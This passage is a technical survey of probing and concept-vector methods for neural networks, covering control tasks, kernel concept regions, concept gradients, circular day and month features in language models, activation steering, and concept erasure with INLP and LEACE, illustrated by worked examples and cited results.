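Researchers had already met a similar problem in language models. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may read the part of speech from the activations, or it may identify the word and memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorisation. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on these labels. Because the labels were assigned at random, this probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

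They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe and layer | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The small neural network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe but much better at memorising, which supports the use of linear probes. Probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the higher accuracy of its probes need not mean that it represents grammar better.

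*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. Its method, which prompts a language model for the label, scored 74% on the control task's random labels and would have counted as unselective, although other tests indicated the opposite. The activations identify the word, so they help with the control task too. Barez and colleagues still describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is too strong here, because a "car" classifier that detects roads has not memorised anything, so it could be highly selective and still be wrong.

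Later controls test specific alternative explanations for a classifier's accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares two sets of questions to look for signs that a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Besides a control with random labels, it requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets. The same control makes sense for concept classifiers, which also compare two sets. If colour and brightness alone separate the concept pictures from the negatives, high accuracy at a deep layer is unremarkable.

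*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help the model recover a correct answer. States from early steps help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the step. To test for this, the researchers created controls by shuffling the real labels among states from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

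This method adapts well to pictures. An analyst could shuffle the label "car" among the photographs with roads, and separately among those without. The shuffled labels would then be related only to roads. In the example at the start of this section, a control classifier could reach 82.5% accuracy. A real classifier with the same accuracy would give no evidence that it detects cars.

### Checks for a concept vector

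The most effective check is to balance the concept set and the negatives before fitting. If roads are equally common in both, the term 0.65*r* in the mean difference becomes zero. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) supports this approach with evidence from language models. It compared probes for properties such as the sentiment of a review and found that equally accurate probes can depend to different degrees on an unrelated attribute. This dependence varied with the probe's training examples. Writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews, but when the examples linked the two, probes depended on it at least as much as on negation, which does accompany negative reviews. Training on examples without the link removed the systematic effect.

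*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking both sets of examples from a single class when looking for the vector of a possible shortcut. For timestamps in a melanoma network, an analyst would compare melanomas with and without timestamps, so that the vector does not also contain the difference between melanomas and harmless moles.

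Balancing works only for features that the analyst has thought of. Maps of the positions that contribute to the classifier's score can reveal other features, such as the sky behind buildings. The analyst can then measure accuracy separately on pictures of cars without roads and pictures of roads without cars. A classifier that detects only roads gets all of these pictures wrong, even though its overall accuracy is 82.5%.

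A vector that passes these tests should also be checked at other layers and with pictures from another source. If the signs of the sensitivities differ, the analyst should report both results, because higher accuracy is not a reason to prefer one. Where editing is possible, Klein's procedure gives the most direct evidence. It changes only the unrelated attribute and compares the effect on the probe's score with that of placebo edits, which should make no difference. For "car", the analyst would remove the road from a photograph, leave the car in place, and compare the change in score with that from an equally large edit elsewhere.

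## Concepts that no single direction captures

Balancing the examples and testing the vector help only if some direction fits the concept. Suppose that in a layer with two activations, zebras lie at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). An animal then has stripes exactly when its two activations have the same sign, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. For any *w* and *b*, the scores *w* · *a* + *b* of the two striped points add up to 2*b*, and so do those of the two unstriped points. A correct classifier would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A line can label at most three of the four points correctly, for example by separating the zebras from the other three.

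The mean difference is zero, because both groups average (0, 0). A linear SVC also gives the zero vector, because the four hinge losses add up to at least 4 for every choice of weights, and *w* = 0 reaches that minimum without any penalty. With real pictures, chance differences would produce a short, meaningless vector, and scaling it to length one would make it look like any other CAV.

A less balanced concept set is more misleading. With three zebras for every tiger, the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5), and a linear SVC with a high *C* points the same way. The SVC labels everything except the tigers correctly, so its accuracy is 87.5% if half the pictures are striped. If the tiger score is −*a*₁ − *a*₂, which is highest for tigers, its sensitivity along this direction is −1.41, so stripes seem to count strongly against "tiger".

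The product *a*₁*a*₂ is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, so if the analyst adds it as a third coordinate, a flat boundary separates the groups perfectly.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same four animals to argue that a network can separate its classes with flat boundaries even when no flat boundary separates a concept. They replace the linear SVC with a kernel SVC, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a useful extra coordinate.

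A linear SVC's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training points, so its score for a new picture is a weighted sum of dot products with them. A kernel SVC replaces each dot product with a kernel κ, a measure of how similar two points are:

score(*a*) = α₁*y*₁κ(*a*, *a*₁) + α₂*y*₂κ(*a*, *a*₂) + … + *b*

Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use the Gaussian kernel, κ(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−γ²‖*a* − *a*′‖²). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. Nearby concept examples therefore raise a picture's score, and nearby negatives lower it.

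With γ = 0.5, the kernel is 0.37 for animals on neighbouring corners of the square and 0.14 for those on opposite corners. By symmetry, all four multipliers are equal and *b* can be zero. The zebra's score is then α × (1 + 0.14 − 0.37 − 0.37) = 0.40α, and the lion's is −0.40α. Over the whole plane, the score is positive exactly where the two activations have the same sign.

The points with positive scores form the concept activation region, which here consists of two opposite quadrants. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its pictures that fall inside the region. If 45 of 50 zebra pictures do, the score is 0.9.

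Unlike concept sensitivity, TCAR is calculated without *h*, the part of the network after the chosen layer, so it does not measure whether a concept affects the output. If a network encodes stripes at that layer but identifies zebras only by their manes, stripes would have a TCAR score close to 1 for zebras but a concept sensitivity of zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested three networks, which classified handwritten digits, normal and abnormal heartbeats, and 200 species of birds. The concepts included loops in digits, types of abnormal heartbeat and 112 attributes of birds. They trained each concept classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested it on 100 new examples. Kernel SVCs were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in the later layers. At the last hidden layer of the bird network, the kernel SVCs averaged 93% accuracy.

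Some of this advantage may come from narrow layers. The digit network's last hidden layer has only five activations. In five dimensions, flat boundaries can produce 764 of the 1,024 possible divisions of ten points into two groups, so they can't produce about a quarter of the ways to group the digits' average activations. In nine or more dimensions, they can produce every division if the points are in general position. Likewise, a flat boundary can divide the four animals in any way unless they lie in one plane. The solvers may also contribute to the advantage, since the linear classifiers used stochastic gradient descent and the kernel SVCs did not.

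Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the scores by correlating each one with the true share of a class's examples that show the concept. The table gives the correlations across all pairs of class and concept.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates that share. A perfect concept classifier would give a correlation of 1 even for a network that ignored the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar count TCAV's link between yellow wings and American crows as an error, but the colour of real crows does not determine how yellow affects the network's crow score. The results show that the kernel SVCs detect the concepts well, but they do not show which score better describes what the network uses.

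Linear boundaries were enough in their medical example. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Linear SVCs could then identify doctors' five cancer grades from the network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network had rediscovered the grades. However, doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so linear SVCs might also have worked on the raw records.

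A region has no single direction, but Crabbé and van der Schaar also define one for each point. They take the point's average similarity to the concept examples, subtract its average similarity to the negatives, and use the gradient of the result as the CAV for that point. With a dot-product kernel, this gives the mean-difference direction everywhere. With the Gaussian kernel above, it correctly points along (1, 1) at the zebras and along (−1, −1) at the tigers. But at (2, 2) it points back towards the zebras, because the local vector points towards where the concept examples are dense, which isn't necessarily where stripes are stronger.

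Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning* (2025), applied the method to every layer of a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The kernel SVCs were more accurate in layers closer to the output. They also grouped the activations automatically and trained SVCs to recognise the groups. This was easier than recognising the concepts, as expected, because the grouping puts nearby points together. These are pilot results for one simple data set.

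### A direction for every picture

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, kept the idea of sensitivity and dropped the fixed vector. They train a second model, *q*(*a*), to predict the concept from the activations. Its gradient ∇*q* is the direction in which the concept increases fastest at that point. The shortest small step that raises *q* by δ is δ∇*q*/‖∇*q*‖², so the class score changes per unit of the concept at the rate

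concept gradient = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) · ∇*q*(*a*) / ‖∇*q*(*a*)‖²

For the four animals, let *q* = *a*₁*a*₂ and let a class score be 3*a*₁*a*₂ = 3*q*. The gradient of this score is (3, 3) at the zebras and (−3, −3) at the tigers, so its dot product with any fixed vector not perpendicular to these gradients has opposite signs for the two animals. The concept gradient is correctly 3 for both.

If *q* is linear, the concept gradient equals the ordinary concept sensitivity divided by the length of *w*, so the two have the same sign. Their sizes can differ greatly, because the concept gradient measures change per unit of the concept, while the sensitivity measures change per unit of distance. Bai and colleagues construct a network in which one concept has ten times the effect of another, but scaling the concept vectors to unit length reverses their ranking. In a trained bird classifier, the choice of scaling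 hardly mattered.

The first test of the method used a small network for which the true effects were known. Each of the two concepts was the sine of an input, and the target was a weighted sum of the concepts. The method's estimated effects had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAVs. The CAV estimates were in different units from the true effects, which may account for some of the CAVs' error.

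In the main test, each method ranked 112 attributes by their importance for each bird photograph, and the score was the share of the bird's actual attributes that appeared in the top 30. The concept gradient found 98% of them on all three networks, while TCAV found 73% on Inception v3, 61% on ResNet50 and 72% on VGG16. A random ranking would find about 27%. As with TCAR, though, the rankings are judged against the attributes the bird has. A network could recognise a species by its beak alone, and a method that reported only the beak would score badly.

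The result also depends on the layer. Suppose two activations in a layer both encode stripes, but the class score uses only the first and *q* happens to learn from the second. The gradients are then perpendicular, so the concept gradient is zero even though the network relies on stripes. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend using the latest layer from which a model can still predict the concept accurately, since later layers tend to contain less redundant information.

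### Concepts as subspaces

A concept may also need several directions to represent it. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The method collects the activations at each position of many images, groups those that lie in a common subspace, and finds the main directions of each group.

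The contribution of a concept that spans several directions can be computed exactly at the last hidden layer, because only weighted sums remain after it. Suppose the class weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and a concept occupies the plane of the first two activations. For a picture with activations (3, 1, 2), the plane contributes 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the class score and the third activation contributes 1. The vector (1, 2, 0) lies in the plane, but the score's sensitivity to it is zero, so an analyst who fitted only that vector would miss the concept's entire contribution.

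In general, the class score, minus its constant term, is the sum of the contributions from all the subspaces and from whatever they leave out. For a photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to include livery, blue lights and tyres. When Vielhaben and colleagues removed the regions matching the concepts from photographs, in order of relevance, accuracy fell faster than with ACE, the earlier method that groups image patches. Versions that forced the subspaces to be perpendicular tended to put the whole object into one concept.

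Vielhaben and colleagues object that concept activation regions cannot measure a concept's relevance to a prediction. This is true of the TCAR score, but not of the local vectors. A limitation of their own method is that users cannot choose the concepts it finds. It could separate the four animals, because the striped ones lie on one line through the origin and the plain ones on another. But zebras and tigers are on opposite sides of the origin, so if the striped line raises a class score for zebras, it lowers that score for tigers.

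### A relationship that a linear classifier missed

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili compared linear and non-linear concept classifiers on a relationship they had built into the training data. They used AlexNet, an early image network, and their dog and cat photographs with correct captions, so a photograph belonged to the class "dog" exactly when it lacked the caption "cat".

At the third layer, they trained a copy of the network's remaining layers to detect the caption. The scores for the two relationships were 0.78 and 0.89, where 0.5 means no relationship. When they used a linear classifier instead of the copy, all four relationships they tested had almost the same score, so the designed pattern disappeared. The caption was evidently detectable at that layer, but not with a flat boundary.

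Another version of the four-point problem used coloured digits. Each digit had two very different colours, such as a blue and a red for "1", chosen so that no flat boundary in colour space separated one digit's colours from another's. The non-linear classifier recovered the relationships here too, with a score of 0.86 for the colours of "1" being necessary for that class and 0.93 for their being incompatible with "0".

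However, a better classifier did not correct the sensitivity, which had the wrong sign with both types of classifier in the test with mismatched captions.

### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts in language models take up more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. The researchers call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A map position could be split into latitude and longitude if the two vary independently, but a circle can't be split this way because the horizontal coordinate of a point on it leaves only two possible vertical ones.

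Each circle lies in a plane, so the representation is still linear in the broader sense of occupying a flat subspace. Within that plane, a line can separate one day from the other six, or a run of neighbours such as Saturday and Sunday, but not Monday and Thursday from the rest. A line can produce only 44 of the 128 ways to divide the seven days into two groups.

If the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle, no single direction represents "one day later". Each shift from one day to the next points about 51 degrees away from the previous shift, and the seven shifts add up to zero. The average for "the following day" is therefore the same as the average for "the day itself", even though each day shifts to a different point.

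Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles in their activations by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of each activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so a circle can be present without being useful for this task.

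They also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day slightly towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

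Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. If so, a linear classifier for "Monday" loses little by leaving out the circular order, which matters only for questions about how the days relate. Days are discrete, so this result may not extend to colour or other continuous quantities.

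The model seems to calculate by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They located the addition in layer 18, where 28 units play a central part. When they copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered with the sum, such as 14, and never with a month.

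This is compatible with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed the model's starting day or month. The circle can store the month while other parts of the network do the arithmetic. Those parts also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with pairs of linear probes, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the position. Linear probes can therefore detect a circle if the analyst fits two and knows which period to look for.

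### How flexible should a classifier be?

A more flexible classifier will often succeed where a linear one fails, but its success is weaker evidence about the network because the classifier may compute the concept itself. For example, a second network trained on raw pixels could detect stripes without using any of the first network's activations.

The digit experiments have the same problem, because whether a digit contains a loop follows from which digit it is. At the last hidden layer, where each digit forms its own cluster, a kernel SVC can learn that the clusters for 0, 6, 8 and 9 count as "loop". It could probably learn an arbitrary group such as 1, 3, 5 and 8 just as well. High accuracy therefore shows that the network distinguishes digits, which was already known, but not that it represents loops. The bird labels also have this weakness, because all birds of a species share the same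 attributes.

An analyst can check for this by assigning random labels to whole digits, as in the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. A stricter test is to train the classifier on loops in 0, 6 and 8, using several other digits as negatives, then see whether it recognises the loop in 9.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili limit the concept classifier's flexibility by giving it the same structure as the rest of the network. This sets an upper limit on what the network could use. It does not show what the network does use, because the classifier can learn a calculation that the network never performs. If the classifier fails to detect a concept, that is convincing evidence that the network cannot use it only if there were enough examples to train the classifier.

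In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, which explains a network by matching its internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear matchings. Sutter and colleagues argue that without that restriction, there is no principled way to balance a matching's accuracy against its complexity.

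The choice of classifier depends on the question. A linear classifier tests whether a unit in the next layer could pick out the concept with one weighted sum. A copy of the later layers tests whether those layers could extract the concept at all. A kernel SVC tests whether similar activations tend to share the concept. This differs from both of the other tests and is mainly useful for finding concepts that a linear classifier misses.

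### What a failed linear fit means

If a linear SVC for "striped" classifies 52% of new pictures correctly, its vector has no demonstrated connection with stripes, which is a good reason not to calculate a sensitivity from it. Neither this accuracy nor a TCAV score near 0.5 from such a vector is evidence that the network doesn't use stripes.

A linear SVC may fail to separate a concept because there are too few pictures, the labels are inconsistent or the solver stopped too early. The analyst may also have chosen the wrong variable, as with the Othello probes trained to detect black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". If more examples and an exact solver do not help, the next step is to fit a kernel SVC to the same pictures. If it succeeds and a control with random labels for whole classes fails, the concept is probably present in a form that no flat boundary captures. Separate vectors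 for zebra stripes and tiger stripes may then work where a single vector for stripes did not. If the kernel SVC fails too, the layer may lack the information, or there may still be too few examples.

The layer affects how much a failure reveals. After the last hidden layer, the network only forms weighted sums, so stripes arranged like the four animals cannot raise a class score as a single quantity. An earlier failure is less informative, because the network can still rearrange its activations. For the four animals, it could calculate

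|*a*₁ + *a*₂| − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|

which is 2 for the striped ones and −2 for the others. Four units that replace negative numbers with zero are enough to compute the two absolute values, and a weighted sum does the rest. A linear classifier that fails at one layer could therefore succeed at the next, so an analyst should test several later layers before concluding that the network has no direction for the concept.

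## Adding and removing concept directions in language models

Most of the tests so far measured how a class score responds to a very small step along a concept vector. In a language model, an analyst can change the activations by any amount while the model generates text, then read the output to see what changed. These experiments show that the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the one that best changes the text.

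### From pictures to prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a list of activations for every token at every layer. GPT-J, for example, has 28 layers and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The analyst therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer. Many choose the last token because a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

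The concept set consists of prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". In half of the prompts, they added an instruction to play a person who is afraid of marriage. The resulting vector may partly represent role-play in general, since only the concept prompts ask for it. Using prompts to play a person with another fear as negatives would remove the role-play part, just as using dotted pictures as negatives for "striped" removes what the two patterns share. Pairs that differ in a single word, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", have even fewer unrelated differences.

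A language model outputs a score for every possible next token. The analyst can compute concept sensitivity as before by replacing the class score with, for example, the score of "she" minus the score of "he". But no single token expresses a poetic style or a fear of marriage, so researchers often generate whole passages and have another model rate them.

Whether a concept seems to have a usable direction can depend on the choice of token. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B by adding their vectors to the activations. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply. The table shows how often the added vector produced the intended concept.

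| Token used to find the vector | Fears | Experts | Moods | Average of five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The last row uses, at each layer, the token that draws most heavily on the added instruction. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare its 78.2% with the 49.3% for the closing marker used in earlier work. Choosing the best fixed token for each group would have given 73.5%, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding a bad token. A failed attempt with one token is therefore poor evidence that a concept has no direction.

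### Detecting concepts in text

Some researchers replace the linear classifier with a recursive feature machine (RFM). This method fits a kernel classifier, whose boundary may curve, and computes the gradient *g* of its output at every training example. The concept vector is the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, meaning the unit vector *v* that maximises the average of (*g* · *v*)². The method then refits the classifier with more weight on the directions that affect its output most, and repeats. For a linear classifier, every gradient equals *w*, so the method would return the direction of *w*.

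Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared RFMs with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows F1 scores for the best single layer. F1 combines the share of texts flagged by the classifier that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations, new kind of query | Toxic chats | Untruthful text |
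|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear regression | 0.922 | 0.617 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic regression | 0.927 | 0.244 | 0.609 | 0.872 |

The RFM has no clear advantage in three of the four columns. The second column tests whether directions learned from answers to questions also detect hallucinations in replies to general queries. Logistic regression was best on the original task and by far the worst on the new one. Its F1 score and 71% accuracy imply that it correctly flagged only about 5% of all texts, compared with about 18% for the RFM. The direction may have been wrong for the new texts, or the threshold may have been too high. Combining all layers narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.638 for logistic regression and 0.720 for the RFM.

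*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared linear probes with RFM vectors on company reports and news, using 2,000 labelled sentences each for environmental, social and governance issues. With the same training and test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the first RFM vector in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The difference was significant in five of the 12.

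This does not show that the probe found better directions, because the two methods weighted the layers differently. The probe consisted of a separate linear classifier for each layer and a logistic regression that learned how much weight to give each one, but Hazenoot and colleagues gave all layers equal weight for the RFM. Beaglehole and colleagues learned these weights for their RFMs too, which may explain why the two studies favour different methods.

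The probe also beat the models' own yes-or-no answers in all 12 combinations, by 6.1 points on average. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information missing from the answers. However, the probe learned from 1,000 labelled sentences while the models received only a prompt, so the probe may have partly learned the annotators' habits. A classifier that used only word counts reached 85.6% for governance, almost as high as the best probe's 86.4%. The gap was wider for environmental issues (88.3% against 95.1%), so the probe used more than vocabulary there.

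### Two tests of use

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, the analyst adds a multiple of the unit vector *v* to the activations, which researchers call steering:

*a*′ = *a* + ε*v*

To test whether behaviour depends on the direction, the analyst projects it out:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

For activations (3, 1, 2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2.6. Projecting out *v* gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose dot product with *v* is zero.

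Adding and removing a concept can give conflicting results. Suppose two activations both carry a concept and the output equals the larger one. If both are 5, adding 3 to the first raises the output to 8, but setting the first to zero leaves the output at 5 because the second is still 5. If the output instead equals the first activation but can't exceed 5, adding 3 to that activation has no effect, while setting it to zero lowers the output to zero.

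Removal can also cause damage unrelated to the concept. If activations for texts about men lie at 10 along *v* and those for texts about women at 12, projecting out *v* moves both to 0, a value that no text produced during training. Moving both to 11 removes the same difference while changing the activations much less.

### Which directions steer best

One study compared seven kinds of direction in Llama-2-7b-chat on the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of sentences where one describes a more pleasant situation than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate, identifying the more pleasant sentence about 83% of the time. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a direction that was right about 78% of the time. Random directions were right about 60% of the time, partly because the researchers flipped each one to point towards the more pleasant sentences.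 But when the researchers steered the model towards pleasant or unpleasant text, logistic regression did significantly worse than the other methods in later layers.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried to remove noise from the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a long list of features. They scored each feature by dividing the difference between its averages in the two sets by its variation within them. They then amplified the highest-scoring features, converted the list back into activations and computed the vectors from those. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of outputs with the intended concept.

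| Concept | Linear probe | Linear probe, denoised | Mean difference | Mean difference, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

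Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 4 to 16 points, although the smallest improvement in their results is 2 points. With 50 prompts per concept, a 4-point improvement is a difference of only two outputs. They tried up to 35 denoising settings, and if they chose the best one using the same 50 prompts, some of the improvement is due to selection. The averages are more informative than any single row. Denoising raised the probe from 10 to 19 points, which only brought it level with the ordinary mean difference.

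The gap is much larger in models that process both pictures and text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tried to change the colour that three such models reported for the objects in 60 real-world images, using 300 swaps among six colours. To change red to blue, for example, they removed each activation vector's component along "red" and added a component of the same size along "blue". The models reported the new colour in 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7% of cases with vectors from probes, and in 84.7%, 88.4% and 95.7% with vectors based on average activations.

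This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the averages came from pictures of single objects. The size of the step also depended on the vector. If a probe's vector for "red" cancels most of what red pictures have in common, those pictures have only a small component along it, so the method adds little blue. A fixed step size would have distinguished the effect of a bad direction from the effect of a small step.

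Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested gender directions in GPT-J by taking paired sentences about "her" and "him" and swapping only the component of their activations along each direction. If this component carries gender, the swap should change the model's next word to match. The probes could classify the sentences, but swapping components along their directions had little effect. Directions from RLACE, a method that searches for the direction whose removal makes linear classification fail, worked better and also worked on some French sentences. Fabien then optimised a direction for the swap itself, which worked slightly better. Fabien later reported that this direction worked much less well on automatically generated pairs, while removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well on them.

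Mean differences are not always the best vectors for steering. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, vectors from linear regression, logistic regression and RFMs all worked better than mean differences, and those from RFMs worked best. For translation between human languages, the methods were about equally good. An analyst should therefore test both mean differences and learned vectors on the intended task.

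### Why one projection may not remove a concept

Projecting out a classifier's vector often leaves information that a new classifier can use to detect the concept. In the earlier example, a layer's first activation is a picture's brightness *β*, plus 1 if the picture contains stripes, and its second activation is *β* alone. The classifier's vector points along (1, −1). Projecting it out turns plain pictures into (*β*, *β*) and striped ones into (*β* + 0.5, *β* + 0.5). The two groups still have different averages, so a new classifier can detect stripes better than chance.

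*Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which fits a linear classifier for the concept, projects out its vector, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier can predict the concept. Each round removes another dimension from the activations, along with whatever else the model represents there.

A single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average activations has the same effect. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant score, under any convex loss, exactly when both groups have the same average activations. The hinge loss is convex, so its average over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. When the average activations are equal, any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score, so its loss can't be lower than that of a constant. *Better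 Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found in experiments that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two groups, let *d* be the mean difference, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. The method then amounts to

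*a*′ = *a* − *d* × [*r* · (*a* − μ)] / (*r* · *d*), with *r* = Σ⁻¹*d*

The vector *r* measures how much of the concept is present, and LEACE subtracts that amount along *d*. In the brightness example, *r* points along (1, −1) and *d* along (1, 0). If half the pictures at each brightness are striped, LEACE changes every picture's activations to (*β* + 0.5, *β*). This removes the stripes completely and preserves the brightness in both activations.

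The formula shows how the best reading direction, *r*, which best detects the concept, differs from the best steering direction, *d*, which best imitates the concept's effect on the activations. The two coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions. If the activations also average zero, projecting out a steering vector is the same as LEACE, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

The Utility comparison fits this account. New classifiers did poorly after the researchers projected out the mean difference or applied LEACE, but projecting out the logistic regression's vector did not lower their accuracy. Even the successful methods left accuracy somewhat above 50% when the new classifier was trained on different sentences, because averages that are equal in one sample differ slightly in another.

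Two groups with equal averages can still be told apart. For the four animals arranged in a square, the striped and plain groups already have equal averages, so LEACE would change nothing and a kernel SVC could still separate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also stay informative if the analyst uses it to rank examples. Suppose three texts with the concept score −1, −1 and 2, and three without it all score 0. Both groups average zero, but labeling every score below −0.5 as the concept gets five of the six texts right.

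### When a probe removes the wrong thing

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that INLP can damage a model even when the concept is easy to isolate. The paper assumes that some activations depend only on the concept and others only on the model's main task, and that the concept's activations are enough to classify every example correctly. It proves that a widest-margin classifier, such as a linear SVC with a high *C*, still uses the main-task activations if they separate the examples closest to the boundary.

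For example, let the first activation represent gender and the second profession. Two texts about women lie at (1, 0.5) and (3, −1), and two about men at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 1). The first activation alone separates them with a margin of 2. Tilting the weight vector to (2, 1) widens the margin to 2.24, because the two closest texts also differ in the second activation. The SVC therefore gives profession some weight, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

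Suppose two new texts are about people with the same profession, and the text about a woman has activations (3, 0.5) while the text about a man has activations (−3, 0.5). Projecting out the SVC's vector moves them to (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6). A model that predicts profession from the sign of the second activation makes the same prediction for both texts before the projection and different predictions afterwards, so trying to remove gender has made a fair model unfair. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining dimension, leaving nothing from which to predict profession.

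Kumar and colleagues report the same failures in experiments on four data sets. The more closely the concept correlated with the main task, the more main-task information INLP removed, until the model did no better than chance. This undermines the common inference that a model used a concept if its performance drops after INLP, because INLP may have removed something else that the model used.

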